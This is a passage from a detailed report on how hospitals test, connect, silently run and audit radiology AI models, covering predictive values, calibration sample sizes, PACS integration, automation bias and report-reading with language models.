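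*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, recommends judging a model mainly by the predictive values radiologists will see in practice, rather than by AUC or sensitivity. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* describes a hospital that did not do this when it installed a model to detect blocked brain arteries in suspected stroke. The model was as accurate as advertised, but a large share of its alarms were false and the radiologists received it poorly. Setting a minimum positive predictive value, calculated from the local disease rate, would have revealed the problem before installation.

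The joint statement also proposes an "enhanced detection rate", which is the number of true findings that the model caught and the reports missed, divided by the number of reports that contain the finding. At Guy's, the rate is 11 divided by at least 70, or at most about 16%. An accurate model can have a rate close to zero if it finds only what radiologists already report.

### Running the model and checking each scanner

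The hospital can run this test without connecting the model to the reading list. At Guy's, staff copied the scans out of the PACS, removed the patients' names and sent them through a research platform to the vendor's cloud. *Establishing a Validation Infrastructure for Imaging* proposes a similar setup outside the clinical systems. According to Helsedirektoratet, quality assurance can provide a legal basis under Norwegian rules for using patient records without asking each patient, but the hospital first needs a data processing agreement with the supplier. The hospital should test the model with the version and settings it would use in practice.

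Staff also have to count the scans for which the model returns no answer. At Guy's, the software rejected 61 scans; 27 showed the wrong body part and 34 had no known fault. Ambrogio and colleagues cite another hospital where the same software rejected 7.3%. Leaving rejected scans out of the calculation makes a model look better than it will be in use, because the software won't mark anything on those scans.

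Good overall results can hide poor performance on one scanner. At Guy's, specificity was 99.9% on one Siemens CT model and 99.4% on another, but positive predictive value (PPV) differed much more. The published figures imply that 5 of the software's 70 marks were false on the first scanner, a PPV of 93%, and 7 of 18 were false on the second, a PPV of 61%. Radiologists who worked mainly with the second scanner would have a much lower opinion of the software.

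Small groups can also make a model look better than it is. Sensitivity on the hospital's Philips scanner was 100%, but only five of the reviewed patients with clots had been scanned on it, and the confidence interval went down to 48%. To estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points on each of three scanners, the hospital would need 139 patients with clots per scanner. If staff compare twenty subgroups, one will probably look bad by chance, so it makes sense to name the few groups that matter in advance and treat findings in any others as a reason to investigate further.

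### The decision

The hospital can accept the model, ask for a different threshold, restrict it to some patients or scanners, or turn it down. In Leeds, an AI board scores each product on a weighted list that includes local performance, clinical impact, ease of use and risk of harm, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What's the best approach for AI implementation?*. In a weighted total, ease of use can make up for poor accuracy. A hospital can avoid this by scoring only the products that have already met its pass marks. *Testing process for artificial intelligence applications in radiology practice* provides a form for recording a local test, which makes the test easier to repeat after an update.

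It is hard to find a published local test that led a hospital to reject a model. The model at Trillium failed its test, because even the upper end of the interval for its sensitivity, 82%, was below the required 85%. Yet Sanayei and colleagues did not report that Trillium rejected it. They suggested monitoring the model's weak spots and warning users about them, and said that a hospital could switch a model off for inpatients if it confused chest tubes with collapsed lungs. Guy's planned a further study on new patients.

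The closest example to a hospital rejecting a product after testing it comes from Diagnostikum Linz, an Austrian outpatient provider. It ran several chest X-ray products on the same past cases and chose one, according to *From AI Evaluation to Impact in One Month*, by the vendor deepc. Hospitals have little reason to write a paper about a product they turn down, so the published record probably understates how often this happens.

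### Calibration takes more patients

If doctors will treat the score as a probability, the test has to check calibration too. One common measure is the calibration slope, b in the equation

log(observed odds) = a + b × log(predicted odds)

Calibration is perfect when a = 0 and b = 1. If a is 0 but b is 0.5, the predictions are too extreme, which the AUC does not show. Patients with a predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) actually have a risk of 75% (3 to 1), and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a risk of 25%.

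Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, worked out how many patients such a check takes. Their example is a model that predicts whether adults admitted with COVID-19 will get worse, which 43% did. Estimating the AUC with a 95% interval 0.1 wide takes 347 patients. Estimating the slope with an interval 0.3 wide takes 949, of whom 408 get worse. They then simulated a perfectly calibrated model at different sample sizes to see how far the observed risk would stray by luck alone:

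| Patients | Patients who got worse | Typical spread in observed risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

A common rule of thumb is to include 100 or 200 patients with the outcome. That is often enough to estimate the AUC but not calibration. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) also found this in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, using a model for leg clots. With 100 cases, the confidence interval was 0.09 wide for the AUC and 0.46 wide for the calibration slope. The required number depends on how common the outcome is and how the predicted risks are distributed, so Riley and colleagues advise calculating it for each model and provide software for this. Calibration should be a priority if a hospital uses a nodule's score to decide who gets a biopsy, but it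 matters less if the hospital sees only marks on images.

### Should local tests replace external validation?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that a test on outside data, usually run once and for publication, should not be the final check on a model. Researchers often choose outside data for their availability rather than their resemblance to the hospitals that will use the model, and even a representative test goes out of date. Some inputs also reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. Youssef and colleagues say that if a model for predicting readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how. They want each hospital to test a model before using it, first on past records and then in silent mode, and to keep retesting and adjusting it, as software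 companies already do with their products.

The evidence on variation between hospitals supports much of this. The accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied so much between hospitals that a hospital could not have predicted its own results from an average, and the locally trained version did better. The argument about working routines is weaker for imaging, because a scan contains less information about how the hospital is run. It does contain some, since the pneumonia models could identify which hospital an X-ray came from.

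Local testing doesn't remove the need for external validation. A single outside test can expose a bad model that hundreds of hospitals would otherwise each have to discover separately. Most hospitals also have too few cases for a comparison like the one between Epic's two versions. Riley and colleagues note that researchers can get enough cases by combining records from several hospitals. Sanayei and colleagues, who designed their method for local use, say that it can't replace larger external tests.

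The proposal also assumes that hospitals can adjust their models, but they usually can't retrain a commercial product themselves. Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for a device maker, explain in *Beyond One-Time Validation* that retraining requires the manufacturer's technical access and may require regulatory approval. They propose at least one external validation before certification, followed by repeated local testing and fine-tuning with the manufacturer's help. They add that this is practical only if the hospital can collect confirmed diagnoses without much manual work, but hospitals can't do that for many imaging findings.

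### What a small hospital can learn

The strongest practical objection to local testing is that many hospitals lack the cases, labels and statisticians. *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System* cites a guideline warning that evaluation may be limited to large institutions with informatics experience. A hospital that does 2,000 chest CTs a year, 1% of them positive, gets 20 positive scans a year. It would need seven years to collect 139, and may well have replaced the scanner by then.

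A test with only 20 positive cases can still detect a gross failure, because a model with a true sensitivity of 50% has almost no chance of finding 18 or more of them. The test is much worse at detecting a moderate loss. A model with a true sensitivity of 75% has about a 9% chance of finding at least 18, the number expected at 90% sensitivity, while a model with a true sensitivity of 90% has a 13% chance of finding 16 or fewer. A small hospital therefore needs good external evidence for the accuracy figure and can use its own test to look for gross failure.

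Collecting enough test cases is easier when the finding is common. Trillium's 410 X-rays were about 1% of the 40,000 it takes each year. Sanayei and colleagues estimated that radiologists could have collected over 80% of the 410 in six months by flagging suitable cases during normal work, although finding the last few rare ones required searching three years of records. But half of Trillium's chest X-rays show some abnormality, and few single-task models detect anything nearly that common.

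Even large hospitals struggle to get enough labelled cases. Guy's stopped at 200 reviewed scans because it had too few radiologists and no funding for more. In *FAIVOR*, Slob, Akhmad and colleagues describe a push-button tool that replaces some of the statistical work by running a model on local data and calculating the results, but it works only with tables of patient data, not images. For departments without data scientists, Awais and Rehman suggest at least testing the model on one representative set of cases, comparing its results with the radiologists' readings, and checking each main scanner and care setting separately. Helsedirektoratet accepts a smaller test if a hospital with similar patients, identical equipment and comparable protocols has already validated the model.

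### From the test to routine use

A model that passes a test on stored scans can do worse in daily use. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* reports that a commercial chest X-ray model had lower sensitivity and specificity in daily practice than on the local test set, partly because it marked more findings that experts considered unimportant.

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework by Shah, Ghodasara and colleagues, therefore treats the retrospective test as the first of four phases. Deployment comes next and begins with a limited trial to check that scans reach the model, that results come back in time and that radiologists can work with them. The hospital extends the model to every site only after this trial. Value assessment runs alongside both phases and covers money as well as benefits such as shorter reading times. Surveillance follows full deployment. Staff watch for drift and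 falling accuracy and decide whether to keep the model.

A retrospective test can show whether the model works on local scans, but not whether it helps, because no radiologist has acted on its output. Youssef and colleagues count local usefulness among the advantages of local validation, but a hospital can measure usefulness only once staff are using the model. A pilot can also show whether the expected savings occur. For example, software that shortens an MRI scan doesn't always shorten the time a patient spends in the room, according to *Deploying Radiology AI That Works, Helps and Endures*.

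## Connecting a model and running it silently

In a retrospective test, staff choose the scans and load them into the model themselves. In daily use, software has to recognise each suitable scan as it arrives, send it to the model and return the result before a radiologist reads the images. A hospital can test this connection in silent mode by running the model on every new patient's scan and hiding the results from clinicians.

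### From the scanner to the model and back

Scanners, the PACS and AI models exchange images in a standard format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). A DICOM file holds an image and a header, a list of fields such as the patient's identity, the type of scan and the body part. One CT examination, or study, usually contains several series of images, which may include a quick overview for planning, the main cross-sections, the same cross-sections processed to sharpen the lungs or bones, and side views. A nodule model may work properly on only one of these series.

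Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe a working example. PACS-AI is open-source software that a hospital installs on its own servers, and it handles a new scan like this:

1. It checks the PACS for new studies, usually every 60 seconds, and reads their headers.
2. If a study fits a model's rules, which can cover the type of scan, the site and the patient's consent, it waits for the scan to finish, copies the study to a local server and starts the model.
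3. It sends the result back to the PACS as a DICOM file, which clinicians open in an image viewer.
4. It logs the input, the output, the time, the model's version and what the clinician did with the result.
5. If a model doesn't run, it shows the reason on the list of studies, such as an unsupported view or a server that ran out of memory.

Selecting scans by their headers works only if the headers are complete. Wen, Quinsten and colleagues examined 963 CT series at University Hospital Essen in Germany for *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization* (2026). The field that records whether the patient was given contrast dye was empty in 413 of them (43%), and in 105 of 113 in a public collection of bowel scans. A hospital that relied on this field to find contrast scans for a liver model would skip many suitable series or run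 the model on unsuitable ones.

Wen and colleagues instead trained software to identify the body region, contrast and image processing from the images themselves. In three trial tasks, 217 of its 222 selections were correct. But all the Essen test scans came from Siemens scanners, and a hospital would have to test the selection software as one more AI tool. A person can also make the selection, as in *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI*, where a radiologist picked out the three series the model needed and sent them to its server. That is manageable in a research project, but it adds work to every scan.

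The result also has to arrive in time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft, says that the analysis should be complete before anyone starts reading. It recommends that the AI software send a completion message to the radiology information system (RIS), which manages the reading lists, and that the scan join the list only then. A hospital that does this also needs a time limit on the wait, because otherwise a scan whose analysis failed might never reach a radiologist.

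Since October 2024, UK hospitals have been required by law to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT and other scans that use ionising radiation, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. The inventory must list the software's current version and the year the hospital installed it.

### What failed in Montreal

Kadoury and colleagues report PACS-AI installations at six hospitals, although one, Polytechnique Montréal, is an engineering school. Only the Montreal Heart Institute and the Ottawa Heart Institute run it on new patients as part of care. The rest mainly use it to analyse stored scans.

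In Montreal, three models run on every coronary angiogram, an X-ray video of the heart's arteries. CathEF estimates how well the left side of the heart pumps, DeepRV grades the right side, and DeepCORO-CLIP looks for narrowed arteries. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform processed 413 studies and created 607 jobs, each a run of one model on one study. Of these, 515 (85%) finished and 92 failed.

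In all 92 failures, the imaging study contained no diagnostic angiogram series, so the platform stopped the job before the model started. Stopping was correct, because a model run on the wrong images would have produced a meaningless number. But the selection rules had let through studies that the models couldn't use. A retrospective test would probably have missed this flaw in the rules, because staff would have loaded only suitable studies.

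A job can finish and still have gone wrong. Over 13 weeks, clinicians in Montreal rated 638 results from all the models there, and 140 of the ratings were negative. Of these, 19 were complaints that the model had used the wrong series or the wrong side of the body. Another 41 were about missed findings, 33 about measurements, 24 about unclear or wordy text, 14 about delays and 9 about other things. The other 498 ratings (78%) were positive, but this doesn't measure accuracy, because clinicians rated only 15% of the results and tended to review cases that the model had flagged or that they disagreed with.

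Kadoury and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor was more often the lack of infrastructure for running and monitoring the model, and rarely the model's performance. The job counts fit this conclusion, since every failure happened before a model started. The ratings fit it less well, because 74 of the 140 complaints were about missed findings or disputed measurements. Kadoury and colleagues also built the platform, and three of them declare financial interests in health or imaging companies.

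On average, the models were fairly accurate on new patients. CathEF had an AUC of 0.84 for detecting a weakened left side of the heart in 207 patients at the two heart institutes, and DeepRV had an AUC of 0.83 in 82 heart attack patients. With DeepRV's help, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72% to 78%. But in heart attacks caused by a blocked right coronary artery, DeepRV's AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. Kadoury and colleagues report no patient outcomes.

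Clinicians are using the results more often. Over six months, the number of procedures in which someone in Montreal looked at a model's result rose from about 50 to about 110 a month. That summer, the platform was processing studies at a rate of about 260 a month, so most results probably still went unread.

### What each hospital has to redo

Two hospitals with the same brand of PACS can't simply copy each other's connection. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) warns that hospitals configure the same product differently. It advises them to map where their data goes, including any changes to DICOM headers, and to show the map to vendors before buying.

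Some of the work can be shared. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that they used to run a lung cancer biomarker model silently at two institutions in New York and one in Munich. The scheduling, the log, the retrying of failed runs and a check against analysing the same slide twice were the same everywhere. The links to local patient records and slide storage had to be developed and tested for each institution. The division is much the same in radiology:

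| Step | Shared between hospitals | Redone at each hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Select scans | The type of series the model needs | Rules that match local headers and series names |
| Run the model | The model and its software package | Network access, security and computing hardware |
| Return the result | The file format | PACS display settings and messages to the reading list |
| Log and handle failures | The log's structure and the retry rules | Who responds, and how long to keep the data |

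Each PACS-AI site needs its own network connection to the PACS and access to graphics processors with at least 48 GB of memory. The same model can also give different results on different computers. Kadoury and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, processed images differently and changed the predictions. They now supply ten test exams with each model, and a site must reproduce the expected results before using it.

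Adding a second model to a working connection can be much easier than connecting the first. Montreal added DeepRV by changing the configuration, without building a new application. This was a favourable case because DeepRV uses the same videos as CathEF. A head CT model would have needed new rules for selecting images and a new check that those rules picked the right series.

A model can also be listed on a platform without being ready to run. Kadoury and colleagues audited every model in the PACS-AI registry and found that the packages for reading heart ultrasound wouldn't build because files were missing. One of the missing pieces was the component that recognises which view of the heart an image shows. One model's fact sheet named the wrong type of scan, and several models lacked their trained weight files. None of these models had reached clinical use, but a list of supported models would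 not have shown the defects.

### What a silent run can find

A silent run tests the model and its connection together. Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. They point out that data in a stored record may not exist yet when the model has to run, and that images from a hospital's live systems may differ from those in a research collection. Epic's sepsis model had the first problem, because it could not produce a reliable score until a blood count came back.

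To find missing scans, staff need a total from the PACS or the RIS instead of the AI software. If a hospital did 1,000 adult chest CTs in a month and the model returned 930 results, staff have to account for the other 70. The failure log may list 40 of them, but the other 30 won't appear there if the selection rules never picked them up.

A silent run also measures the full delay before a result is ready. In Montreal, CathEF and DeepRV took about 4 seconds per study and DeepCORO-CLIP about 18. The platform adds to this because it checks for new studies only once a minute, then has to wait for the scan to finish before copying the files. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* likewise notes that, for brain MRI, a run time of under a minute leaves out data transfer, image preparation and failed quality checks.

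A silent run can directly show how many alerts staff will get, which a test on an enriched sample can't do. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial model silently for two months at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester, on 13,802 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. The model can detect 124 findings, and the trusts had to decide which of them should move an X-ray up the reading list as possible cancer. About 138 of the patients would be expected to have a cancer visible on the X-ray.

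| Findings selected | X-rays moved up | Per day, all seven trusts | Expected cancers caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 10.8% | 25 | 125 |
| 32 | 21.6% | 50 | 132 |
| 41 | 37.9% | 87 | 134 |

A group of radiologists, radiographers and chest physicians settled on the 32 findings. Using 41 would have moved up about 2,250 more X-rays in two months and caught about two more cancers.

The X-ray counts in this table are more reliable than the cancer counts. Two months was too short to learn which patients had cancer, so Bramley and colleagues assumed a rate of 1% and took the model's sensitivity from 1,282 earlier patients with confirmed lung cancer. The radiologist's original report had noted an abnormality in all of those patients, so the model may do worse on cancers that radiologists miss. Some of the team work for the model's maker, Annalise.ai, or for Sectra, which supplied the platform.

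*High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent mode can't directly show savings in workload or reporting time, but staff can still learn from the run. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests collecting cases in which the model spotted something difficult, along with its false alarms and misses, and using them to train staff before the model goes live. If staff review results while patients are still being treated, they need a rule for what to do when the model has found something the radiologist missed.

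### How long it should last

Silent runs have no agreed length. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage of evaluation as "conceptually unsettled". In its 2024 guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists tells hospitals to set dates at the planning stage for silent mode and for going live, but it gives no minimum length for the silent run.

How long the silent run should last depends on what the hospital wants to measure. Suppose it runs a model on 20 scans a day and expects about 15% of them to fail, as in Montreal. Measuring the failure rate to within 3 percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.03², or about 545 scans, which would take four weeks to collect. Collecting the 13,900 scans needed to measure sensitivity in the earlier example would take almost two years. It therefore makes sense to estimate sensitivity from past cases,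 as in Manchester, and use the silent run mainly to measure failures, delays and alert numbers. The run should also include every scanner, as well as nights and weekends, when different staff may name or send scans differently.

Reaching a planned end date doesn't show that the connection is ready, so the hospital can set pass marks for this stage too, such as the share of eligible scans that get a result, the longest acceptable delay and the number of alerts per day. If the model misses one, staff can fix the cause and repeat the run, or drop the product. At 3R, a Swiss network of imaging centres, a model that passes silent mode goes to a pilot at one site before the wider rollout, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *The five-year experiment*. A model can also return to silent mode later. PACS-AI's procedure is to do this if the model's performance for one group of patients falls too far behind,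 and to go back to an earlier version if the problem continues.

### Results in different places

Each new product can add another place for the radiologist to look. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a chest CT for which one tool writes its findings into the PACS, another puts a risk score in its own worklist and a third needs a separate login. Each tool defines "urgent" differently, and the results arrive at different points in the reading. The article relies on the head of a company that sells software for combining these results, but the problem is plausible, because a radiologist who has to check three places will sometimes miss a result or sign the report before the last one arrives.

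The simplest file format for a model's output is a secondary capture, a copy of the image with the marks drawn permanently on it. Most systems can show it, but nobody can switch the marks off, and other software can't easily extract the measurements. DICOM Segmentation stores an outline separately, so the radiologist can hide it. DICOM Structured Reporting stores findings and measurements as coded data, and Radiology Today notes that hospitals have long used it for ultrasound measurements and CT doses. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft accepts secondary captures for now but prefers the other two formats, partly because trainees should read the scan before seeing the model's marks. However, *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that some PACS viewers don't fully support these formats, so a hospital may have to use secondary captures even if its model can produce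 the others.

With several single-task models, an unmarked scan can also be ambiguous. A model may have looked for a brain bleed and found none, the model may have failed, or no model may have looked for one. The draft asks AI platforms to send with every study a list of the abnormalities they checked for, along with the sensitivity and specificity for each.

Poor integration can cancel out the benefit of an accurate model. In a knee MRI study at 3R, radiologists reported faster when the model's results went straight into their structured reports. When they had to make extra clicks or open a separate series, the model saved no time or slowed them down.

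## Auditing accuracy after a model goes live

Once clinicians can see a model's results, the hospital audits the model's accuracy. Staff take the scans from a set period, compare the model's output with a reference standard and count the errors, much as in the first local test. They repeat this every few months or years to check whether the original figures still hold. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that ten of its participants were not monitoring their AI, largely because many of their projects were still at an early stage. In their initial evaluations, they commonly compared past AI results with radiology reports by hand.

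### The Royal College's procedure

The Royal College of Radiologists published a monitoring procedure for UK hospitals in March 2026. It starts with the inventory of AI software that the law requires, and suggests adding AI devices that the law doesn't cover. Staff need this record for an audit because scans from before and after an update test different versions of the model. The law requires only the year of each update, but the exact date is more useful because staff can then sort the scans by version.

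The department then decides what to monitor in three areas:

- People: do staff use the model as intended?
- Process: does the model receive all the right scans and return results promptly?
- Product: does it detect findings accurately?

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes problems in the first two areas at the Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own. One new user wanted the results of a kidney stone model but kept responding to body composition results that appeared in the same viewer. A model that maps nerve pathways on brain MRI stopped running after the name of a scan series changed. An accuracy audit would have missed both problems because it covers only the scans that a model has processed.

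The Royal College prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the reference standard for accuracy, but accepts radiology reports or follow-up scans. Staff also compare results across scanners and look for patterns, such as one type of disease that the model keeps missing. They raise any problems with the vendor and at the department's regular meetings on errors, and report incidents to the UK regulator. One named person is responsible for all this and updates the clinical director. Each hospital sets its own audit frequency, sample size and thresholds for action according to the risk to patients.

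### An audit of a pneumothorax model

The Royal College gives an example protocol for a model that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. The first audit takes place in silent mode. Staff compare the model's results with the radiology reports, and an expert reviews every X-ray where the two differ. Staff then calculate sensitivity, specificity, PPV and the enhanced detection rate, which here is the share of all confirmed pneumothoraces that only the model found.

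Once the model is live, they repeat the audit and also read the emergency department's notes, because emergency doctors often act on an X-ray before a radiologist has reported it. If those doctors recognise more pneumothoraces than they did during the silent phase, the model is probably helping, although a change in staff or patients could also explain the increase.

A department with little time can do a simple audit by reviewing only the X-rays that the model marked, which gives the PPV. For an in-depth audit, software searches all the reports for pneumothorax, ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax", so staff also find cases that the model missed.

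The Royal College gives a hypothetical example of when to act, in which disagreement between the model and the radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The department would review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax results more closely until it understood the cause. These numbers are not a recommended threshold. If each audit covered 100 X-rays, disagreements would rise from three to eight, which could easily happen by chance. Each audit would need about 257 X-rays to detect such a rise reliably.

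The disagreement rate is also a poor guide to missed cases. If 1% of X-rays show a pneumothorax and the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, disagreement rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The hospital therefore has to measure sensitivity separately, using confirmed cases.

### How many cases an audit needs

To detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁, the hospital needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

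patients who have the condition. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if sensitivity hasn't changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The test is one-sided, because the hospital is looking only for a fall, and it uses the normal approximation, which is rough for small samples. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4) / 0.1]², or about 69. The model would miss about 7 of those 69 patients at the old sensitivity and about 14 at the new one.

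| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed positives needed | Time at ten a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 2 months |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 7 months |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | Over 2 years |

Even seven months is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the hospital knows the original sensitivity was exactly 90%. If that figure comes from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs about 157 positives, or 16 months of cases. If sensitivity falls halfway through the audit period, including the cases from before the fall makes it look smaller than it is.

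Large hospitals can collect cases of a common condition much faster. *Long-term Real-world Performance of a Pulmonary Embolism Detection and Re-prioritization Algorithm* (Xi, Long and colleagues, 2025) audited software that detects lung clots at two Texas hospitals, where radiologists reported 3,565 clots in just over three years. At that rate, collecting 69 cases takes about three weeks.

The hospital must also keep the model's outputs as long as the audit needs them. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts. The platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers lost one trust's data because they extracted it too late.

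### Cases that the model and the radiologist both missed

In the Royal College's protocol, an X-ray counts as a true negative if the model and the report agree that there is no pneumothorax. If both are wrong, nobody reviews the X-ray and the audit records the missed pneumothorax as a true negative.

Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax during the silent phase. The model finds 80 and the radiologists find 90. If the radiologists' ten misses are all among the model's 20, the audit finds 90 cases and puts the model's sensitivity at 80 / 90, or 89%, instead of 80%. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, both would miss only about two patients, and the audit would give 80 / 98, or 82%. The misses are likely to be related, because faint abnormalities are hard for anyone to see. Xi and colleagues found that radiologists spent longest on scans where they reported a clot that the software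 had missed, which suggests that those scans were harder for people too.

At Northwell Health, a US hospital group, specialists reviewed every disagreement between Aidoc's lung clot software and the radiologists on 32,501 CT scans (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*). The software missed 15% of the confirmed clots, while radiologists who could see its results found 99.2%. Both figures are probably too favourable, because a clot that the software and the radiologist both missed would not have been reviewed. The specialists also sided with the software in 11.3% of the disagreements, so an audit that treated the radiologists' reports as correct would have counted some of the software's correct answers as errors.

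To find cases that both the model and the radiologist missed, a hospital can have an expert reread a random sample of the scans they both called negative. Even a few hundred scans give only a rough estimate of how many cases were missed, as in the lung clot test at Guy's. For conditions that usually become apparent later, staff can instead search for patients who came back with a clot within weeks or were diagnosed with cancer within a year or two.

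### Radiologists who have seen the model's answer

After the model goes live, the radiology report is no longer independent of it. In the example above, radiologists in the silent phase found ten pneumothoraces that the model missed. If an unmarked X-ray now reassures them and they overlook five of the ten, five more patients go undiagnosed and the reports contain only 85 cases. The audit then puts the model's sensitivity at 80 / 85, or 94%, up from 89%, even though the model hasn't changed.

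Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software to detect lung clots. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive results at first and 12% by the second year. An audit that used their reports as the reference standard would have shown the software's positive predictive value rising from 70% to 88%. But an auditor couldn't tell from the reports alone whether the radiologists had learned that the software was usually right or had stopped checking it properly.

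Luis and colleagues had the same difficulty in their simulation. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's results on 180 X-rays over ten sessions. At one trust, experienced radiographers accepted about 72% throughout. At the other, where trainee radiologists took part around their normal duties, acceptance rose from about 70% to about 83%, although no individual reader's change was large enough to rule out chance. Luis and colleagues, several of whom work for the platform's maker, say they can't distinguish justified trust from automation bias without a reference standard. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer.

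This weakens one of the shortcuts the Royal College allows. The College says that an audit meant only to detect change may not need to establish the truth in every case, provided staff use the same method each time. But the radiologists are part of the method, and they change as they get used to the model.

To get an answer that is independent of the model, the hospital can ask a second radiologist to read a random sample of scans without seeing the model's output or the original report. It can also have radiologists record their own reading before the model's result appears, or check the model against biopsies and later scans. The silent phase is valuable because it is the only period when every report is independent of the model.

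### Marked scans and voluntary ratings

The simple version of the pneumothorax audit can't reveal missed cases, because staff look only at the X-rays that the model marked. A model that began missing half of the pneumothoraces it used to catch would keep the same PPV if its false alarms also halved. Searching the reports of unmarked X-rays finds the missed cases that a radiologist caught, and rereading a random sample of those X-rays gives an estimate of the rest.

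The random sample is essential if no radiologist reads the unmarked scans. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that would report normal X-rays by itself, which would leave no human report to compare with. The paper proposes that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the software classified as normal. Waiting for staff to report incidents would probably not be enough, since they report few problems with medical devices.

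Ratings from clinicians are also incomplete, as in Montreal, where clinicians rated only 15% of the results. At the Mayo Clinic, radiologists can accept, reject or send back the results of four algorithms, but they can also use a result without doing any of these. For many of its other algorithms, the clinic relies on staff to submit a support ticket when they notice an error. A hospital can get more representative ratings by asking clinicians to rate every result in a random sample and publishing the share they left unrated. Cook and colleagues have better evidence than ratings for three algorithms that outline organs or blood vessels. The clinic saves the outlines after specialists correct them, so staff can measure how much correction the algorithms' outlines needed.

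### Using language models to read the reports

Reading thousands of reports by hand is the most tedious part of an in-depth audit. A language model can read each report, decide whether it mentions the finding, and compare the answer with the imaging model's output. But when the condition is rare, even a small error rate in the language model can distort the result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 head CTs show a brain bleed and the imaging model catches 45, a sensitivity of 90%. If the language model misreads 2% of the 950 negative reports as positive, it adds 19 false bleeds. If the imaging model marked none of those scans, its sensitivity appears to be 45 / 69, or 65%. A person can correct this by checking the 24 apparent misses instead of all 1,000 reports.

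Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, used nine language models to check the accuracy of Viz.ai's software for detecting brain bleeds. The models read the conclusions of 29,766 head CT reports from 14 hospitals. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the language models and the software disagreed. In 236 (14%), the conclusion was too vague or incomplete for the radiologists to tell whether there was a bleed. On the remaining 1,490, the best language model had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 72%. A common mistake was to count scalp bruising as bleeding inside the skull.

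Those error rates would be lower on ordinary reports, because the sample consisted mainly of disagreements. Newer language models would probably do better, but they can't recover a finding that a report leaves out. The Viz.ai software's score also depended on the choice of language model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the software scored 0.52 against GPT-4o and 0.57 against the majority vote of all nine models. Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is more reliable than one. The higher score doesn't prove this, since a reference standard can agree more closely with the software without being more accurate. The radiologists had also seen the software's results before writing their reports.

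Flanders and colleagues also describe a study by Rohren and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 Turbo read reports from 332,809 head CTs. Radiologists checked 200 cases and found that ChatGPT had missed one bleed and that none of the reports was ambiguous. But the imaging software had marked all 200 scans as positive, so the check doesn't measure the error rate for unmarked scans, which would include any bleeds the software missed.

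Aidoc's *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring* summarises a study of the company's own lung clot software. The software's result differed from what a language model found in the radiology report in 373 of 11,999 scans (3.1%), so radiologists had about 25 scans a month to review. In 111 of the 373, the software had marked a clot that the language model did not find in the report. The system issued alerts for 29 of these because no radiologist had engaged with the software's result, and four were real clots. In the other 262, the language model found a clot in the report that the software had not marked. If the language model was right about all 262, the software missed about a fifth of the 1,285 clots.

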